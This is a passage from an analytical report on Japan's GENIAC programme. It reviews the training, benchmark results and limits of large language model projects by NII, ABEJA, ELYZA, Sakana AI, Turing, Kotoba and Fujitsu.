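Besides lack of time, faulty training settings were a problem. NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 172B alpha1 and alpha2* describes two versions, trained on 0.7 and 1.4 trillion tokens, that performed far below expectations because of those settings. NII released both for researchers to study, in keeping with its promise to publish failures.

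The probable cause was a setting called adam-eps, which NEDO says the group found to have a large effect. Adam is a standard method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The size of each adjustment is proportional to:

m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, which shows how to change a parameter to reduce the error, and v is a running average of the gradient's square. The small constant ε, or adam-eps, prevents division by zero. In a very large model, the gradients can be so small that ε is no longer negligible compared with √v. The adjustments to the parameters then become too small, and the model learns slowly.

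NII continued training on other machines after the project. It released a preview in September after a third of the training, and announced beta2 after two thirds in *Release of LLM-jp-3 172B beta2*. NII announced the finished model in *A Fully Open Large Language Model with Approximately 172 Billion Parameters* on 24 December 2024, four months after the cloud period ended. By then, it had trained the model on all 2.1 trillion tokens, well beyond the original commitment.

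LLM-jp gives Japanese MT-Bench scores of 5.14, 6.72 and 7.57 for the three stages. Some of the improvement probably came from better instruction training, which the group also revised between versions. The finished model was still weak in coding, at 4.85, and maths, at 3.75. In slides published by the education ministry (MEXT, 2025), NII reported that the model was better than GPT-3.5 on average in the group's own set of tests and close to GPT-4 on some tasks. Stockmark's comparison gave it a lower score of 6.53, below Tanuki.

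NII described the model as fully open because it had published the training data as well as the model. But LLM-jp requires approval for access to the base model, and the licence restricts redistribution and certain uses. NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 Series Instruct2 and Instruct3* offers smaller models, of up to 13B parameters, under the Apache licence.

The group's LLM-jp-4 models of 2026 are much smaller than the 172B model. One has 8B parameters, and the other is a mixture of experts with 32B, of which it uses about 3B for each token. NII trained them on 11.74 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as it used for the 172B model. Training the 8B model took about a quarter as much computation as training the 172B model, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

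The new models are likely to be clearly better than the old one, although their Japanese MT-Bench scores of 7.54 and 7.82 are close to its 7.57. GPT-4o scored 7.29 in the same comparison as the new models, but Nishizawa and colleagues list it at 8.6 in 2024, so the grading was probably stricter in 2026. The new models are also free for commercial use under the Apache licence.

### How the developers chose the award winners

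GENIAC gave five awards at the final presentations on 10 September 2024. According to METI, the participating developers chose the winners by peer review. Preferred Elements won the Technical Model Award for taking on technically difficult work and the Knowledge Award for sharing what it had learned. Yusuke Oda of NII won the Community Award for taking an active part in GENIAC's events.

Peer review made sense for the awards for sharing knowledge and building the community, since the developers knew best who had helped them. It was a less reliable way to judge the models, because the voters were also competitors and METI did not publish the voting rules or the number of votes. NII's model also had more than three months of training left at the time.

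## The six projects that adapted existing models or built specialised ones

The other six developers used their computing power for narrower purposes. ABEJA, ELYZA and Fujitsu continued training open models from abroad, Sakana AI looked for ways to make models smaller, Turing worked on driving, and Kotoba worked on speech. Starting from an existing model makes success harder to judge, because a good score may come more from the original model than from the new work.

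### ABEJA's larger vocabulary

ABEJA started with Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model that the French company Mistral AI had released at the end of 2023. Mixtral's vocabulary had few Japanese words, so it split Japanese text into many small pieces. ABEJA added Japanese tokens before continuing the training. *Megatron-LMとGKEで作るMixtral 8x7Bの継続事前学習*, by ABEJA's Kentaro Nakanishi (中西, 2024), reports that the same Japanese web text came to about 400 billion tokens with the old vocabulary and 260 billion with the new one. Each token takes about the same computation to process, so ABEJA could train on that text with roughly a third less computation. It prepared about 450 billion tokens, nearly two thirds of them Japanese and the rest English and code.

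The company trained the model with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for spreading a large model over many chips. Engineers had to add Mixtral's experts to the software themselves, along with a penalty that stops the router from sending most tokens to the same few experts. They also had to rearrange Mixtral's parameters into Megatron-LM's format. A mistake could have damaged the model without causing an error message, so they converted the parameters back and compared them with the originals.

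The training failure that ABEJA reported in May 2024 came from the number format. In the older format, fp16, values above 65,504 become infinite, and further arithmetic on them can produce "not a number". The replacement, bf16, also uses 16 bits but trades precision for range, so it can represent numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸. The team first suspected its training settings. The failure did not occur when ABEJA trained a model from scratch, perhaps because the new model produced smaller values than a trained one.

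ABEJA then made a 100B model by merging models based on its version of Mixtral. NEDO's *LLMの社会実装に向けた特化型モデルの元となる汎化的LLMに関する研究開発・事業成果概要* reports that ABEJA's models beat Swallow-70b-instruct-hf, then the best Japanese model. The original target was a top score among open models of about 100B, but the summary doesn't compare ABEJA's model with any of that size.

ABEJA also worked on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model. This lets a company use its own documents without retraining the model. ABEJA's system beat Swallow by more than 10%, though on a test ABEJA had created itself. ABEJA also trained a model to call other software in response to Japanese instructions, an ability AI agents need.

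ABEJA published its work as promised, releasing training data, code and models and describing its methods on its blog. One of the models, *Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1-japanese-alpha*, is a version from partway through training.

In the next cycle ABEJA switched to smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which were a better starting point and made the 100B size unnecessary. 大谷, 服部 and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen2.5-32B/7Bの日本語継続事前学習*, trained a 32B model on an additional 100 billion or so tokens. It scored 8.29 on Japanese MT-Bench and did better overall than Alibaba's 72B model, but it sometimes mixed Chinese into its answers. NEDO reports that a version designed for step-by-step reasoning later beat GPT-4o.

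### ELYZA's extra layers

At the meeting in May 2024, ELYZA still planned to build a mixture of experts. It later switched to depth up-scaling, which makes a model larger by adding layers. *Developing “Llama-3-ELYZA-JP-120B” Using Depth Up-Scaling* (Hirakawa, 2025) explains the design in detail. ELYZA took Meta's Llama 3 70B, which passes text through 80 layers in turn, and copied some of them to make 140. Each layer has about 0.86 billion parameters, so the 60 extra layers added about 51 billion and brought the total to 122 billion.

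Neither Hirakawa nor NEDO explains why ELYZA dropped the mixture of experts. Hirakawa says ELYZA used depth up-scaling because continued training normally leaves a model's size fixed, which ELYZA thought limited how good the model could become. ELYZA had chosen a mixture of experts to make the model cheaper to run, but the layers added by depth up-scaling made it slower and more expensive.

Even before further training, the model enlarged with copied layers scored only about 3.7% below the original on one of ELYZA's tests. The team had decided against layers with random values because data can bypass a layer in this type of model, so training might have left the new layers doing nothing. Averaging neighbouring layers failed badly, and some of the resulting models produced only exclamation marks.

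ELYZA then trained the model on about 160 billion tokens, using 32 nodes for 15 days. By the usual estimate, each chip ran at about 36% of its maximum speed. The 32 nodes were most of what the second call's grants could probably support for all three developers, so ELYZA either received a very large share of the grants or paid for some of the nodes itself.

To check whether the extra layers helped, the team gave the 70B model the same Japanese training and compared the two at equal amounts of computation. The larger model was worse at first but overtook the smaller one after about 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than 3% of the way through its full run.

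Finally, ELYZA trained the model on about 100,000 example conversations and averaged several versions of it. ELYZA had also planned to train it on people's preferences between answers but ran out of time.

The finished model beat GPT-4 on three tests:

- Japanese MT-Bench, where its biggest improvement over ELYZA's 70B model was in maths
- ELYZA Tasks 100, a set of 100 complex instructions that ELYZA had written
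- the general language part of Nejumi Leaderboard 3

ELYZA tested its own model and used OpenAI's models to grade the first two tests. GPT-4 was also no longer OpenAI's newest model, and ELYZA used its successor, GPT-4o, to grade ELYZA Tasks 100. Beating GPT-4 therefore does not quite show that ELYZA met its goal of matching leading global models.

ELYZA also collected data on Japanese law and administrative procedures for specialised training. NEDO reports that the resulting model beat GPT-4 on tests of knowledge and understanding of this field. This may be the more useful result, since Hirakawa calls the larger model's gains "relatively modest" and sees few practical uses for it. The best use Hirakawa suggests is creating training data for other models, because a company could run the larger model briefly and then switch it off.

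### Sakana AI's three ways to make models cheaper

Sakana AI proposed work on distillation, MoE and reinforcement learning, but later replaced the last two with sparsity and evolutionary model merging. NEDO credits the project with a new technique in each of the three final areas.

In distillation, a small model may learn poorly from a large one that is far more capable. Sakana AI's method, TIKI, sets a target between the two. NEDO says the company used it to build a model of under 2B parameters with high performance for its size, but gives no score.

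A language model stores information about every token it has read so far, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Sakana AI's sparsity work produced a design called Meta Memory, which keeps only part of this information and reduced memory use to about a fifth. NEDO's summary does not show how much accuracy the model lost, if any.

Evolutionary merging combines the parameters of existing models in many ways, tests the results and repeats the process with the best ones. It needs far less computation than training a new model. Sakana AI's version, CycleQD, produced a model about as good as GPT-3.5 Turbo for roughly a tenth of the cost. That performance was modest by August 2024, but the project aimed for efficiency, and the saving is its most concrete result.

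Other developers gave Sakana AI the New Model Award, apparently for this work. According to METI, the company's Takuya Akiba was pleased that all three lines of research had succeeded.

Some of Sakana AI's research from the same period was not part of GENIAC. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's evolutionary algorithm creates capable AI models by merging existing ones* describes the company's first models made by evolutionary merging. NEDO credits the company's GENIAC project only with CycleQD, which it calls a new way of applying that method. Misaki's *Establishing an Evolutionary Design Methodology for Foundation Models* (2025) reports on a separate project that used the TSUBAME supercomputer to create training data for models that handle images and text.

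It is less clear whether the project produced The AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI announced in August 2024. Akiba mentioned it at the final presentations, but NEDO does not include it among the project's results.

NEDO's summary describes the small models as the first step towards linking several models and then building autonomous agents. Digital Today reports that Sakana AI's later system, Fugu, coordinates several AI models and scored 92.9 on the coding test LiveCodeBench, compared with 89.8 for Anthropic's Fable 5. The report does not connect Fugu to the GENIAC grant.

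### Turing's models for driving

Turing wanted a model that could understand a traffic scene the way a human driver does. Most self-driving software learns only from camera and sensor data. Turing sought to add a language model, whose general knowledge might help in situations that are rare in driving data.

Turing began with text, taking English examples based on a Google dataset, adding answers and machine-translating 50,000 of them into Japanese. At the interim meeting in May 2024, it presented a 7B language model trained partly on this material. Turing considered it the best public model of its size in Japanese. The company then combined language with vision, using pictures and text from Wikipedia and public sets of questions about images. The largest model it produced was Heron, a vision-language model with 73B parameters. Turing said that Heron's performance was among the best in Japan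 and published the model and datasets.

NEDO gives one score for the project, 0.799 on JGLUE, which is higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. JGLUE contains only text, so the score doesn't measure how well a model can interpret a picture or drive a car.

Turing's most important product for driving itself was the CoVLA dataset, which combines driving video with descriptions of each scene and the path the car took next, so a model can learn to connect the scene with what the driver did. In METI's *GENIAC Held a Kickoff Event for Selected Developers!* (2024), Turing's Yu Yamaguchi said the company had collected over 3,000 hours of 3D driving data during the first cycle. That is less than a third of the 10,000 hours in its plan, though Turing may have used other video too.

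Turing had always planned to put a model in a car only after the project, and NEDO's summary reports no driving test, even in a simulator. In the second cycle, according to NEDO, a Turing model scored 6.53 on the leaderboard for CARLA, a driving simulator. If this is the leaderboard's main driving score, the maximum is 100. The company also built a 15B version of Heron that NEDO ranks as the best open vision-language model under 70B on a Japanese leaderboard.

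Turing (2026) announced in March that a model of about 2B parameters had driven a car on public roads. The model used camera images and language to choose the steering and speed ten times a second. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 1.7 metres between decisions. The need to run without delay on a car's computer was probably one reason the model was so much smaller than the 73B Heron.

Turing originally wanted to sell its own electric cars, but by the second cycle it planned to supply driver-assistance systems to carmakers and parts manufacturers. *Turing secures funding for autonomous driving push* (Saha, 2025) reports that the parts maker Denso was among the investors when Turing raised 15.27 billion yen in shares and debt in November 2025. In June 2026, Turing announced joint research with Denso and Subaru, again with GENIAC support (Turing, 2026).

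### Kotoba's speech models

Kotoba trained models that take in sound and produce sound directly. A typical voice assistant instead uses one system to turn speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and another system to read it aloud. Each step takes time, and the text loses information such as the speaker's tone.

The company met its targets for model size and data. NEDO's *End-to-End 音声基盤モデルの開発・事業成果概要* reports that the company collected 500,000 hours of Japanese and English speech and trained models of 1.3B and 7B parameters. The models could speak fluent Japanese, imitate a voice and translate speech between Japanese and English.

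Kotoba had few established Japanese tests to use. It had planned with Tohoku University to create new ones that others could also use. It launched TTS Arena Japanese, where people compare computer-generated voices, and created a dataset for telling speakers apart in call centres. NEDO says Kotoba's speech received better ratings than OpenAI's and Google's.

The arena had collected just over 1,200 ratings, spread over several systems. The margin of error would have been about three percentage points if every rating had compared the same two systems, so it must have been larger. Kotoba also ran the arena and entered its own model. The result is encouraging for such a small company, but it is weak evidence of a lead over OpenAI and Google.

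Kotoba's translation was less advanced than its chief executive, Noriyuki Kojima, first made it sound. At the final presentations in September 2024, he listed simultaneous interpretation among the models' abilities. A month later, he said the company would use the second cycle to move to simultaneous interpretation from sequential interpretation, in which the system waits for the speaker to finish.

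Kotoba won the GENIAC Presentation Award for its talk at the September event. It soon opened a test version of its speech generator, which Kotoba Technologies announced in *Selected for the second phase of the domestic generative AI development project*. For the second cycle it planned an 8B model and 600,000 hours of speech, a third of it synthetic. Kotoba Technologies (2025) told a translation association that it was one of the three largest GPU users in that cycle's group of 20.

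The company has since concentrated on live translation. Kotoba Technologies' *We have raised USD 11.83 million (≈ JPY 1.7 billion)* says it provided real-time captions for the main speech at an Nvidia conference in Japan in 2024. The company raised the money to turn its technology into commercial products.

### Fujitsu's knowledge graphs

Fujitsu hoped to make language models reliable enough for law, finance and medicine, where users must be able to check how a system reached its answer. Knowledge graphs suit this purpose because a model can show each link it follows between facts. To answer "In which country was this film's director born?", for example, a model follows links from the film to the director, then to a birthplace and a country.

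Fujitsu (2024) planned to save time by training one base model and then specialising it in two ways. NEDO describes how it did this:

1. Fujitsu continued the training of Mixtral 8x7B on about 300 billion tokens. These included 2.1 billion tokens of text paired with matching knowledge graphs, so that the model could learn to translate between the two.
2. It trained one copy on 27,860 examples of finding relations in a text. This model builds graphs.
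3. It trained another copy on 49,429 questions that take several steps to answer. This model reasons over graphs.

Fujitsu tested the models in Japanese and English against its target of a ten-point lead, with these results in August 2024:

| Test | Fujitsu | GPT-4 | Best existing method | Fujitsu's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions, Japanese | 82.3 | 62.9 | 72.7 | +9.6 |
| Multi-step questions, English | 73.8 | 78.0 | 85.04 | −11.2 |
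| Finding relations, Japanese | 68.77 | 27.4 | 68.73 | +0.04 |
| Finding relations, English | 52.7 | 14.2 | 80.7 | −28.0 |
| Predicting legal judgments, Japanese | 54.4 | 66.7 | 66.7 | −12.3 |
| Predicting legal judgments, English | 25.0 | not given | 29.2 | −4.2 |

Fujitsu missed the target on all six tests, though only narrowly on the Japanese multi-step questions. NEDO describes the two Japanese results where Fujitsu led as the best in the world, but a lead of 0.04 points is too small to mean much. The large wins over GPT-4 at finding relations are also less impressive than they look, because Fujitsu had trained its model on thousands of examples of this task, while GPT-4 is a general model.

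Compared with earlier methods, the graph-building model did much better in Japanese than in English. One likely reason is that Fujitsu prepared its knowledge-graph training for Japanese, which NEDO calls a world first. Researchers had also worked on the English tests for longer, so the existing scores were harder to beat.

The legal judgment test was the closest to Fujitsu's intended market, and Fujitsu's model did worse on it than GPT-3.5 in Japanese. A program scored only whether the prediction was right, and no legal expert checked the reasoning. NEDO states that the models did not yet offer the compliance and explainability that important business systems need, which was the reason for the project.

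Fujitsu planned to publish the models and testing code and to use the technology in a RAG product that searches knowledge graphs. At the final presentations, it said it also planned further work on Takane, its Japanese language model for businesses.

### What METI and its suppliers thought of the cycle

At the final presentations on 10 September 2024, METI's Takuya Watanabe said that the first cycle had strengthened Japan's ability to develop generative AI. Watanabe thought that developers should now improve their models for specific needs, instead of starting from the technology, and make more use of data.

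Toshitaka Yasuhara of Google Cloud Japan praised the University of Tokyo's Tanuki model and its developer community, and expected demand for specialised models to grow. Ken Otani of Microsoft Japan thought many developers had moved from general models to specialised ones during the cycle, citing Kotoba and Stockmark. These are poor examples, because Kotoba had proposed a speech model and Stockmark a business model from the start. ELYZA's work on law would have been a better example.

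Mana Murakami of Nvidia said that the programme had significantly strengthened Japan's basic research and brought its work international recognition. All three companies supplied the computing power or the chips, so they had a commercial interest in the programme's success, and METI was judging its own policy.

METI's report of the event does not discuss value for money. Judging that would require knowing what the developers would have built without the grants, which had a combined budget of 9.45 billion yen. Some were already capable of large projects. ELYZA had built a 70B Japanese model by March 2024, two months before it won support, and Fujitsu had helped to train a language model on the Fugaku supercomputer. Kotoba was less than a year old when it was chosen, so the grant probably made more difference to what it could attempt.
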